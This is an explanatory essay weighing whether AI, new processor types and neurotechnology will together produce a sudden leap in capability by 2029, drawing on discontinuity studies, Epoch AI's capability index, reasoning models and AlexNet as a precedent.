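# Will the convergence of AI, novel hardware and neurotechnology produce a step change in the near term?

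## What is the convergence claim, and who makes it?

Technology convergence is the idea that separate technologies advance one another, or merge into one system, and so achieve more together than each would alone. One version concerns artificial intelligence (AI), new kinds of computer processor, and neurotechnology, which means devices and methods that record, stimulate, map or imitate nervous systems. Several policy bodies and researchers expect these three to strengthen one another, and some of them write as if the gains will be sudden. A sudden gain in the near term, here meaning by the end of 2029, could appear in AI systems, in devices that connect brains to computers, or in the people who use either.

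### The three technologies

Most current AI rests on machine learning, which *Bridging Brains and Machines* (Shankar, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes as designing algorithms that use data to get better at a task. The result is a model, a very long mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, developers repeatedly run the model on examples, measure how wrong its output is, and slightly adjust every weight in the direction that reduces the error. Running the finished model on new material is called inference. During inference, a language model typically produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

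Both activities consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. In a model with 100 billion weights, all of them active, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a single token takes about 200 billion operations. Training requires around three times as many operations per token, because the software must also trace the error back through the whole model, and a large training run covers trillions of tokens.

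The processor also has to fetch the model's weights from memory. If there are 100 billion weights of one byte each, that means moving 100 gigabytes before the model can produce its next token. Operators reduce the burden by using each transfer to serve many users, but moving the data still takes a lot of time and energy. Engineers call this problem the von Neumann bottleneck, after the mathematician John von Neumann, whose 1945 computer design separated memory from the processor.

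Developers do most of this work on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of simple operations in parallel. "Novel hardware" covers processors that depart from the general-purpose GPU. Some are digital but handle a narrower range of arithmetic. Analog chips represent numbers as voltages or currents, and optical chips represent them as light. In-memory computing does the arithmetic inside the memory array, so the weights don't have to move. Neuromorphic chips are partly modeled on the brain, with units that exchange brief signals, as neurons do, and keep memory beside computation.

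Most neurotechnology either reads electrical signals from the nervous system or stimulates it to change its activity. *AI and Neurotechnology*, a briefing from Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight centre, distinguishes internal devices, which surgeons implant, from external ones. External devices are less invasive but also less capable. The usual external method, electroencephalography (EEG), picks up faint electrical activity through the scalp, whereas implanted electrodes can record individual neurons. A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns brain activity into commands for a machine, or sends signals into the brain. The decoder, now usually a machine-learning model, translates the activity into commands.

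These devices sample very little of the brain. Researchers can record from thousands of neurons at a time, out of about 86 billion, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Neuroscience* (2026). A small sample can still be informative, because neurons act in parallel and partly duplicate one another. *Neuroscience* compares a brain region to a choir of a thousand voices, in which 1 percent of the singers give a fair idea of the music. The comparison applies only to a single region, and a few thousand neurons are fewer than one in ten million of those in the whole brain.

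### Convergence as product and as process

A 2002 US report popularised the phrase "converging technologies" for nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. The fullest recent definition is in *Technology convergence* (2025), a chapter in the science and technology outlook of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

The OECD uses "convergence" in two senses. It can mean the product that results when technologies combine, and BCIs are among the OECD's main examples. It can also mean the process by which people, disciplines and institutions bring technologies together. One of the two forms this process takes is co-evolution, in which technologies develop in tandem and each drives the other forward. The OECD's example is that advances in computing hardware make AI more powerful, but full co-evolution would also need AI to improve the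 hardware.

Fusion goes further, integrating knowledge and tools from different fields so completely that a new field appears. The OECD describes a project at the Wyss Center, a research institute in Geneva, that comes close. The partners in this USD 23 million programme want to build implants that record from the brain, decode the activity on the chip, and use the result to stimulate the spinal cord precisely. The device, which is still a research aim, needs electrodes, an AI decoder and a suitable processor, and would fail if any of them were missing.

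The distinction matters for judging claims of sudden progress. Co-evolution should make the technologies themselves improve faster, while a fused device can feel like a leap to the person who receives it even if every part has improved at the usual pace.

### Six directions of help

Three technologies give six ways in which one can help another:

- AI to hardware. Machine learning can help engineers to design processors and to run them. The OECD's examples come from quantum computing, where machine-learning methods correct errors in qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) and fit algorithms to the quirks of an individual machine.

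- Hardware to AI. Faster or more frugal chips allow larger training runs and cheaper inference. Shankar and colleagues see a promise of savings of several orders of magnitude in energy from event-driven chips. The OECD is cooler about quantum machines. It cites a researcher who sees expectations falling, because qubits hold their state for tiny fractions of a second and struggle with the volumes of data that neural networks involve.

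- AI to neurotechnology. A programmer can set a fixed threshold on a brain signal to detect some simple state, but the right threshold differs from person to person. Shankar and colleagues therefore regard machine learning as the only realistic general method of interpreting brain data for BCIs.

- Neurotechnology to AI. People learn language from a small fraction of the text that AI models require, so a better grasp of how brains compute might improve AI, as the Stanford Emerging Technology Review suggests. Shankar and colleagues also report the opposing argument, that the brain is needlessly complex as a blueprint and that developers should copy only high-level functions such as reasoning.

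- Hardware to neurotechnology. An implant has little room and little power, and it must not heat the tissue around it. Decoding on the device, as in the Geneva project, depends on small and efficient processors.

- Neurotechnology to hardware. Knowledge of neurons can shape the design of chips. Shankar and colleagues describe a robot with a neuromorphic circuit of organic electronics that learned to avoid a heated cup, by strengthening the connections between the sight of the cup and the heat. That is a conditioned reflex, a long way from the work of a large AI model.

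Neurotechnology contributes to AI and chip design through knowledge of the brain. A better implant helps neither field until somebody extracts a usable principle, or usable training data, from its recordings.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The convergence claim has a weak form, in which AI, novel hardware and neurotechnology help one another advance at an ordinary pace, and a strong form, in which combining them produces sudden gains soon.

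Evidence for the weak form does not also support the strong form. Suppose that better chips have improved AI models every year for a decade. That help is already part of AI's past rate of progress, so more of the same would only continue the trend. The strong form requires one of the six kinds of help to become much larger than it was, or several to reinforce one another. Much of the writing on convergence consists of examples of help, which cannot show which form is true.

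### Who holds which view

The World Economic Forum, best known for its annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, makes the strong claim in *Technology Convergence* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini. The Forum holds that well-coordinated combinations of technologies produce "capabilities that feel like step changes, not increments." The paper covers eight domains: AI, computing, engineering biology, robotics, advanced materials, spatial intelligence, quantum technology and next-generation energy. It treats neurotechnology as an application of these domains, not as one of them.

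Every industry organises itself around limits such as scarce skills or slow testing, and a combination of technologies can shift several of these limits at once. Each new combination then becomes an input for the next, which the World Economic Forum likens to "a chain reaction of progress." In its framework, technologies combine, value chains reorganise around the combinations, and capabilities compound as more organisations adopt them. These cycles run in parallel and reinforce one another, but they can also stall.

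The World Economic Forum is far more careful about timing in the same publication. According to the preface, convergent innovation "does not unfold on a predictable schedule." Its leading example is the electric car, which appeared in the late nineteenth century and then stalled for decades, partly because batteries were poor and there was no system for making, charging and maintaining the cars. So the Forum takes the strong view of how large the gains can be but leaves open how soon they will come.

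One of the World Economic Forum's five detailed cases combines AI, computing and neurotechnology in non-invasive BCIs. Five years ago these needed gel electrodes and long calibration sessions, and their signal was too poor for much beyond basic research. The Forum credits the improvement since then to several technologies maturing together, and expressly not to a single breakthrough. Its main example is a Dutch project in which pilots fly virtual-reality missions while an EEG system estimates their mental workload. The software makes the mission easier when it detects overload and harder when the workload drops. In a related simulated-flight study, researchers could tell with 87 percent accuracy whether a pilot had taken in a cockpit alert. Without an earlier figure for the same task, this result doesn't show how fast the technology is improving. The Forum acknowledges that full-scale deployment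 remains limited.

The evidence comes from two years of expert interviews, workshops and case studies, according to the launch announcement, the World Economic Forum's *Technology Convergence Is Redefining Competitive Advantage* (2026). For the first edition, the World Economic Forum's *Technology Convergence Report* (2025), analysts matched 238 component technologies and filtered them down to 23 combination patterns with established applications and notable recent breakthroughs. Because this method excluded failures from the start, the sample can show a good deal about how successful combinations work, but not how often or how fast combinations succeed. The study judges convergence by the competitive advantage it gives companies, and Capgemini sells the kind of integration work that the study recommends.

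The OECD's position is closer to the weak form. It sometimes uses stronger language, as when it writes that AI "promises to supercharge" the integration of digital technologies. But its main interest is in what governments can do to bring disciplines together, and it acknowledges that the empirical basis for policy on convergence is "arguably still limited." Only one of its four case studies, on quantum technology, is about new computing hardware, and there the OECD finds no market-ready results yet. Its evidence comes from published research, accounts of particular institutions and, for consumer brain devices, a number of patents, which describe devices but don't establish how well they work.

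Shankar and colleagues make the most ambitious claim about where convergence leads. In a survey that grew out of a computational neuroscience course at the University of Georgia, they present neuroscience, neuromorphic computing and artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities) as converging on a single research paradigm. But they also observe that the three disciplines often progress "in parallel rather than in concert," which makes their convergence more of a proposal than a finding. One open problem they list is how to combine neuron-like event signalling with the large pre-trained models that dominate AI today. The survey is based on a wide reading of the literature and includes no new experiments on the rate of progress.

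The Stanford Emerging Technology Review, a yearly guide for US policymakers, runs counter to the strong claim. The seven Stanford contributors listed in its neuroscience chapter, from fields such as biology, bioengineering and psychiatry, warn that popular interest in the brain far exceeds scientific understanding of it, which leads to "overhyped claims" that revolutionary advances are imminent. They judge that year-over-year advances tend to be incremental, because scientists understand how neural circuits work in only a few areas of the brain, nobody has solved the problem of implanting electrodes safely, and research gets slower and more expensive the closer it comes to human patients. Funding is a further constraint, since the budget of the BRAIN Initiative, the main US programme for brain research tools, fell from $680 million to $402 million in 2024.

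This is an expert judgement, not a measurement, and it concerns neuroscience, so it is little guide to how fast AI or processors will improve. The chapter also reports that in about fifteen years biologists went from profiling individual cells to building atlases of 100 million cells in one study. The contributors think the cost of a routine brain atlas could fall from millions of dollars to under $10,000 within ten years. Tools for observing the brain can evidently improve much faster than our understanding of it. Stanford's experts do not reject convergence itself. The 2025 edition of the Stanford Emerging Technology Review called it one of the most important hallmarks of the moment. That is compatible with the weak form of the claim, and the disagreement is over whether the change will be sudden.

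This dispute is hard to settle from policy reports because they rarely make predictions that anyone could check, which would need a quantity, a threshold and a date. The dated numbers they do give tend to be market forecasts. The OECD cites an estimate of USD 6.2 billion for the global BCI market by 2030. Policy Horizons Canada quotes a forecast that the market for neurotechnology devices will grow from USD 13.47 billion in 2023 to USD 25.66 billion in 2028, or about 14 percent a year. Sales are a poor proxy for capability. The same Canadian briefing notes that consumer headsets have limited evidence of efficacy and that research suggests a placebo effect.

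Policy Horizons Canada gives one of the few dated expectations about a capability. It says commercially viable products that turn thought into text without surgery "could appear in the next ten years," citing a newspaper article from May 2023. The briefing doesn't specify what speed or error rate such a product would have to reach. It was published in 2025, so the ten years end in 2035, well past the end of the near term.

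## What would count as a step change, and what produces one?

Almost any technology looks sudden to people who didn't watch it develop, so a claim of sudden progress needs a measure of suddenness. A step change here means either a jump or a change of rate. A jump is a one-off gain that puts a technology well ahead of its earlier trend, after which the old pace may resume. A change of rate is a lasting rise in the speed of progress, to at least double the earlier speed, so the gap from the old trend keeps growing.

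### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump by how many years early it arrived. AI Impacts is a group that researches the future of AI, and it studied past technologies to learn how often progress breaks from its trend. Its method comes down to one formula:

size of jump in years = (new value − trend value) ÷ yearly progress

The trend value is what the technology would have reached by now at its earlier pace. In AI Impacts' example, a technology scored 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year, which gives a trend value of 610 today. If a new development takes it to 800, it is 190 units ahead of the trend, which is a jump of 95 years at 2 units a year.

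Many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage each year, not by a constant amount. The formula still works if you replace every value with its logarithm, which turns steady percentage growth into a straight line. Suppose the efficiency of a type of chip doubles every year, and a new chip is eight times as efficient as the trend predicts. Eight is three doublings, so the chip is three years early. If efficiency had been growing by only 10 percent a year, the same chip would be about 22 years early. The slower a field has been improving, the more years early any given gain will be.

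Whether an advance counts as a step change also depends on the shape of the trend chosen for comparison. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship that seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no full record of the largest ships, so it used British warships as a stand-in. Against a trend of constant percentage growth, the *Great Eastern* was around 400 years early. But the warships' growth followed a curve that steepened much faster, and against that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

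### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts collected data on 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. It called a jump "large" if it was worth at least a century of earlier progress, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to leave little doubt that the new point broke from it. Ten events passed both tests:

- the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt
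- the *Great Eastern*
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge in New York
- the Paris Gun, a German long-range cannon of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- a ceramic superconductor that worked at a far higher temperature than earlier ones

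Twelve of the 38 trends contained at least one jump of this kind. Averaged over the trends, the rate of such jumps was about 0.1 percent a year. Pooling the years of all the trends lowers the rate to about 0.02 percent, because a few trends include thousands of years with very poor data. In the average trend, large robust jumps supplied about 14 percent of all progress, and the rest came in smaller or less distinct steps, even though AI Impacts had collected these trends in the hope of finding jumps.

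That way of choosing trends is the study's main weakness as a guide to the future. AI Impacts describes its results as a loose upper bound on how often similar technologies jump. The researchers may also have missed some jumps because they covered some trends only for limited periods, a smaller error in the other direction. The sources were often unreliable. Grace expects many details to be wrong, but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten events.

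Jumps were most common in what AI Impacts calls product features, meaning qualities that are good to have but not the main point of the product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps worth ten or more years of progress, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. None of the six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product does its job had a century-sized jump.

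The history of the *Great Eastern* suggests why. The ship never filled its holds, and it lost money for years before its owners sold it to lay cable. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of their trend in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar, though its evidence on cost was weak. Builders can push a single feature very far if they sacrifice everything else. The number of electrodes in an implant and the energy a chip uses per operation are such features. A jump in either is easier to achieve than a jump in what people can do with the device, and is weaker evidence of a step change.

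The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't looking for jumps. He judged each one mainly from its encyclopedia entry and concluded that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big and assumed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That leaves four in 50, which he rounded up to a 10 percent chance that a given technology ever makes such a jump. For technologies that do jump, he put the chance at about 1 percent a year, so the overall figure is again about 0.1 percent a year.

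The agreement between the two estimates is weaker support than it looks. Sempere's "third" was a guess, and his 1 percent a year leaves out the centuries before 1750, while AI Impacts' average includes some very long early histories. For AI, Sempere used his experience as a forecaster, without a formal calculation, to raise his estimate to a 30 percent chance of a large jump at some point, with a 2 percent chance of it arriving each year if it comes at all.

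The end of 2029 is a little over three years away. At 0.1 percent a year, a given trend has about a 0.3 percent chance of making a century-sized jump by then. Sempere's figures for AI would raise that to about 2 percent. Both numbers apply to a trend named in advance. Someone who follows 20 unrelated trends has about a 6 percent chance of seeing at least one of them jump, even at the lower rate, and can then present it as the one that mattered.

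### A threshold for a fast-moving field

A century of progress is far too high a threshold for a step change in AI, though it is reasonable for bridges. The pace of recent AI models shows that even AI Impacts' lower threshold of ten years is too high.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score called the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch sets the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and the score of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 150.

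Combining tests of unequal difficulty takes some statistics. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains the method for a related index of mathematical ability, which has the same two fixed points. Each model gets an ability, θ, and each question gets a difficulty, b, and a number, a, for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The chance that a model answers correctly is then

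1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is one half. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best match the models' answers. Because it estimates both together, it can compare two models that took different tests, provided other models link those tests.

Since September 2024 the best score on the ECI has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. A ten-year jump at that rate would be 140 points. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores about 126, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166. A ten-year jump would therefore require, in one step, more than three times the progress made since GPT-4. A test that strict would exclude almost everything of interest. In AI Impacts' own data on chess programs, one point in 2008 was four years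 ahead of a very smooth trend, but neither that point nor the famous 2012 advance in image recognition qualified.

A better threshold for AI is two years. A gain counts here as a jump if it puts a technology at least two years ahead of its trend within about six months. The number is a working choice, and 18 months or three years would also be reasonable, but two years is well above the ordinary scatter of results. Epoch AI calculated a range that should contain the next record-setting score nine times in ten, and in September 2026 the top of that range was 5.5 points above the trend line, or less than five months of progress. Two years is also more than half the time left until the end of 2029, so a jump of that size would invalidate most plans for the period.

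On the ECI, a jump would now mean a score 28 points above the trend. A change of rate would mean a lasting increase in the trend's growth, from 14 points a year to at least 28.

A great deal of ordinary progress could happen without meeting these thresholds. Epoch's trend line reaches about 170 at the start of 2027. If it continued at the same pace to the end of 2029, a much longer extrapolation than Epoch's own, it would reach about 212. AI models would then have gained more than they have since GPT-4, but this would not count as a step change.

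Nobody has a good base rate for two-year jumps. AI Impacts didn't count jumps of less than ten years, and Grace lists the distribution of smaller steps as an open question. Small jumps must be at least as common as huge ones, so 0.3 percent is too low an estimate for them. Counting by years may also suit slow fields better than fast ones. About 1.4 percent of new data points in AI Impacts' data were large robust jumps. Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen reasoning models in turn set a new ECI record, about one every two months. At that pace, if each new record had a 1.4 percent chance of being a jump, the chance of at least one by the end of 2029 would be roughly 25 percent. This figure is no more trustworthy, since a record in ship size may take decades of work and an AI record may take weeks. But because the method gives either 0.3 percent or 25 percent, depending on whether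 you count by years or by records, its result is weak evidence.

### A test case: reasoning models

The best recent candidate for a step change in AI is the arrival in September 2024 of reasoning models, language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer. To train them, developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, software checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones.

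Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130.0 in June 2024. That is a gain of 4.2 points in 15 months, or about 3.3 points a year. At that pace the best model in December 2024 would have scored 131.6. OpenAI released a reasoning model called o1 that month, and it scored 142.7. It was therefore 11.1 points above the trend, which makes it about 3.4 years early, and the whole gain came within six months of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On this calculation the reasoning models were clearly a jump. (Scores shift slightly between editions of the index, and the figure for o1 comes from a later edition than the one for GPT-4. Using a single edition throughout gives 3.2 or 3.7 years.)

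However, the calculation overstates o1's jump because it starts from GPT-4, which was itself an outlier. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) refers to GPT-4's "record run" at the top of the index, and no model beat it for almost a year. Starting a trend at an unusually high point makes the progress that follows look slow, which makes later gains look like bigger jumps.

With two other starting points, o1's lead over the trend is smaller and falls short of the two-year threshold. Epoch AI fitted a line to the ten record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. This line rises by about 6 points a year, and o1 is about 1.3 years ahead of it. A line that begins in December 2021, before GPT-4, rises by 8.3 points a year, and o1 is about one year ahead of it.

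Those lines also have problems. The line that rises by 6 points a year includes models released after the first reasoning models, and some of them may have benefited from the same training methods. The scores of early models are also very uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval for GPT-4 runs from 114.6 to 132.7, which is wider than the entire gain from GPT-4 to o1. At most, the index supports the claim that o1 arrived 1 to 3.5 years early, and whether it was a jump depends on the baseline.

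The evidence for a change in rate is better. The current rate of 14 points a year is a little over twice the 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In Epoch's longer comparison, which begins in 2021, the rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a factor of 1.85 (90 percent interval 1.3 to 3.1). So the increase is just above or just below the threshold of two, again depending on the baseline.

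In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI tested eight possible shapes for the trend, including a single straight line, several smooth curves, and separate lines for models with and without reasoning. It fitted each shape to the earlier data on four measures and checked how well the shape predicted the following months. The separate lines did best on three of the four: the evaluation group METR's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time), the ECI and an index of mathematics. On these three, the lines show a one-off gain when reasoning models arrived and progress two to three times as fast afterwards.

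The fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have been training for. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it might miss a real change. Epoch points out that the three measures that did show acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can easily check an answer. The rate of progress in other areas may not have doubled.

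It is also uncertain whether the change was abrupt. Smooth curves also fitted some of the measures well, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its earlier method fits a single breaking point, although real accelerations may be more gradual. That method placed the break in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, probably because it requires the two parts of the line to meet. A line that can't jump has to start climbing early to pass near the later scores.

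The cause of the gain is clearer than its size. Around the same time, developers expanded reinforcement learning and let models use more computation for each answer, without needing a new kind of processor. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek come close to a controlled experiment. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and, 25 days later, R1, a reasoning model that shares V3's initial training. V3 scores 133.1 on the ECI and R1 scores 139.7, so the extra training was worth about a year of progress at 6 points a year. Epoch AI estimates that it raised the total training computation by less than a fifth. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, a type of Nvidia GPU. The closest thing to a step change in recent AI therefore came from new training methods on existing kinds of chip, with no contribution from neurotechnology.

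It does fit an older pattern. Fifteen of AI Impacts' 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any material was known to superconduct had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year before the discovery of the ceramic superconductor in 1987, and rose by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it is correct, one jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, and the two forms of step change will often occur together.

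### Steady progress that crosses a threshold

Some jumps have unusual causes. Grace lists several that may have combined to produce nuclear weapons: a newly discovered source of energy, a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and a late realisation that such weapons were possible. The Paris Gun may have been feasible for years before anybody had a reason to build it, because it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Both kinds of event are hard to forecast. Other jumps come from steady progress, and these are more useful for judging claims about convergence.

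The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is a good example of a step change. For centuries, the fastest way across had been by ship. Alcock and Brown crossed in about 16 hours in a modified bomber, at around four times the average speed of the fastest passenger liner. AI Impacts counts this as a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

Aircraft themselves had not made such a leap. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and a crossing needed a range of about 1,600 miles. Over the next 16 years planes got faster by an average of roughly 6 miles per hour a year. The transatlantic record reflected all of these gains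 at once when planes gained enough range to make the crossing.

The intercontinental missile of 1957 shows the same effect in a more extreme form. A ballistic missile flies unpowered for most of its journey, so its range depends on its speed when the engines stop. To cross the Atlantic at its narrowest, it needs about 7,000 knots, ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth. The previous record for carrying a weapon across was 288 knots, set by an aircraft in 1945. The first missile with enough range therefore had to beat that record more than twentyfold, however gradually rockets had improved. The Soviet R-7 reached about 10,000 knots, which AI Impacts counts as a jump of about 500 years.

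Grace argues that someone following the trends could have predicted this. Rockets were gaining speed faster than planes, and a simple calculation gives the speed needed for intercontinental range. The same approach works for other technologies. You would look for a newcomer that is improving faster than the established technology on the measure people care about, but isn't yet in use because it fails some separate requirement. Examples might include a very efficient chip that can't yet hold a large AI model, or a brain implant that decodes speech well but doesn't last long enough to justify surgery. If the newcomer isn't improving faster, it will meet that requirement without causing a jump.

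Whether a technology counts as a step change depends largely on what the user needs. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, took 16 hours to send a message of 98 words, whereas the fastest ships took more than a week to carry a letter. For a message of 140 characters, AI Impacts calculates that the cable brought a jump equal to 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate. For messages longer than about 1,400 words, a ship was still faster, so the cable brought no progress.

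AI models with high benchmark scores can also fall short of what a user needs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch would expect of an employee, including the two models at the top of the ECI. If that standard works like the range of an aircraft, employers could see little benefit from several years of rising scores and then a great deal in a short time. But an office job consists of many tasks with different requirements, and models may meet them one by one, which would make the benefit gradual.

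### Gains that depend on one another

Convergence could also produce a jump if improvements in different parts of a system are worth more together than separately. As an invented example, suppose that a processor uses 70 percent of its energy for arithmetic and 30 percent for moving data to and from memory.

Suppose one group of engineers cuts the energy used for arithmetic by a factor of 100, and another cuts the energy used for data movement by a factor of 10. The last column of the table applies the logarithmic version of the jump formula, assuming efficiency had been growing by 40 percent a year.

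| Improvement | Energy needed (100 before) | Saving | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic 100 times cheaper | 0.7 + 30 = 30.7 | 3.3-fold | 3.5 |
| Data movement 10 times cheaper | 70 + 3 = 73 | 1.4-fold | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.7 + 3 = 3.7 | 27-fold | 9.8 |

Together, the two improvements cut energy use about 27-fold, six times the product of their separate savings (3.3-fold and 1.4-fold). This is because each improvement removes the obstacle that was limiting the other. Once arithmetic uses little energy, data movement accounts for 98 percent of the energy that remains, so an improvement in data movement that would have saved 1.4-fold on its own saves 8.3-fold.

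This is a version of Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a program runs when only part of it can speed up. The same reasoning applies to energy or money. To calculate the improvement in the whole system, we divide each part's share of the total by the factor by which that part has improved, add up the results, and divide 1 by the sum.

The calculation is the best argument for expecting sudden gains from convergence. It doesn't require any single technology to leap. Several can improve separately for years with little visible result, until the last necessary part arrives and the full benefit appears. (A self-reinforcing loop, in which AI speeds up the design of its own hardware, would be a different mechanism, since it makes the parts themselves improve faster.)

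But engineers know Amdahl's law better as a warning that the parts left unimproved limit the total saving. In the example, if arithmetic used no energy and nothing else changed, the saving would be only 3.3-fold, because data movement would still use 30 percent of the original energy. Even a small unimproved part can greatly reduce the saving. Suppose that the chip also spends 5 percent of its energy on converting signals from one form to another, with 67 percent for arithmetic and 28 percent for data movement, and that nobody improves the conversion. The combined saving drops from 27-fold to about 12-fold.

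The same limit applies outside the chip. If energy makes up a fifth of the cost of running an AI model and the other costs stay the same, a 27-fold cut in energy use reduces the total cost by only 19 percent. An announcement of a huge improvement in one component is therefore weak evidence of a jump in the whole system unless it includes the other components' costs.

Adding more technologies to a system can make sudden progress less likely, since the parts rarely mature together and the slowest one limits the whole system. Grace asks whether trends that depend on many parts are smoother for this reason, so that the top speed of cars would rise more evenly than engine power, and engine power more evenly than the energy in the fuel. She finds the idea intuitive but notes that, if it were right, the basic physical measures in AI Impacts' collection should have been the most erratic, and they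 weren't especially prone to jumps.

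## Have new processors caused jumps in AI before?

The best precedent for a new kind of processor suddenly advancing AI is AlexNet, a program that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. It combined an old idea from the study of vision with chips designed for video games and an unusually large collection of labelled photographs.

### AlexNet

The contest used ImageNet, a database of photographs that people had labelled. Programs had to sort the photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each photograph. The error rate was the share of photographs for which all five guesses were wrong.

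AlexNet is a convolutional neural network. Its first layer slides small filters across a picture, and each filter responds to a simple pattern such as an edge or a patch of colour. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns, and the last layer picks a category. The filters start out random and improve during training. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes how a University of Toronto team led by Alex Krizhevsky trained AlexNet, which has 60 million weights, on 1.2 million photographs. Training took about 90 passes through the set, which lasted five to six days on two GTX 580s, graphics cards made for gaming. The network was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one card, so the team put half of it on each.

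AlexNet won with an error rate of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. This slightly overstates its lead, because the winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had also trained on a much larger set of photographs. A single network had an error rate of 18.2 percent, and averaging five networks that used only the contest's own data gave 16.4 percent. The runner-up also averaged several programs, so the fairest comparison is probably 16.4 percent against 26.2 percent, a cut of more than a third.

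AlexNet was probably a jump, but the contest had run only twice before, and a trend with two or three points is too short to show how large the jump was. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet three years ahead of the trend if the error rate would otherwise have fallen in a straight line, four years if its logarithm would have, and six years if 1 divided by the error rate would have risen in a straight line. All three figures exceed the two-year threshold for a jump. The lead is even larger against conventional programs alone, because the best one's error rate fell only from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 26.2 percent in 2012. At that pace of one percentage point a year, AlexNet was about ten years early.

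AlexNet's effect on the speed of progress may have mattered more. In the year before it, the best published error rate on the 2010 test fell from 28.2 to 25.7 percent, a reduction of about 9 percent. By 2015, according to the Toronto team, neural networks had cut the error rate by a further factor of three, or about 31 percent a year. Progress was roughly four times as fast as before in proportional terms, but only about 1.4 times as fast in percentage points. The proportional measure is more sensible, because each point is harder to gain when few errors are left. The acceleration fits Grace's observation that faster progress often follows a jump. It is harder to judge from this contest how long the acceleration lasted, because the networks had fewer and fewer errors left to remove. The better of two human annotators had an error rate of 5.1 percent, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI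 to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*.

Part of the acceleration came from researchers changing their minds about neural networks. Around the time of AlexNet, the leading computer-vision conference rejected a paper by the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Within a year or two of AlexNet winning the ImageNet contest, most of the field had switched to neural networks.

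AlexNet needed GPUs, but researchers had run neural networks on them since at least 2004, eight years earlier. The Toronto team had to write fast GPU software for convolutions, and it credited the people who built ImageNet with the "essential missing ingredient". Like the first non-stop transatlantic flight, AlexNet became possible when separate lines of steady progress finally met all the requirements at once.

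AlexNet is also the closest thing to a precedent for a convergence of all three technologies. Neuroscientists and psychologists had proposed that vision relies on a hierarchy of feature detectors, but they didn't know how a brain or a machine could learn one. Backpropagation, a training method popularised in the 1980s, gave machines a way to learn one. AlexNet also included a step modelled on how active neurons suppress their neighbours, which lowered its error rate by 1.2 percentage points. But the main idea from brain science was decades old by 2012, and no recent advance in neurotechnology played a part.

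### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that research ideas often win because they suit the available chips and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. Most of the components of deep neural networks existed by 1989, but the hardware and software of the time held them back. The von Neumann bottleneck made ordinary processors very slow at multiplying large tables of numbers, and the most popular programming languages in AI suited a rival approach based on logical rules.

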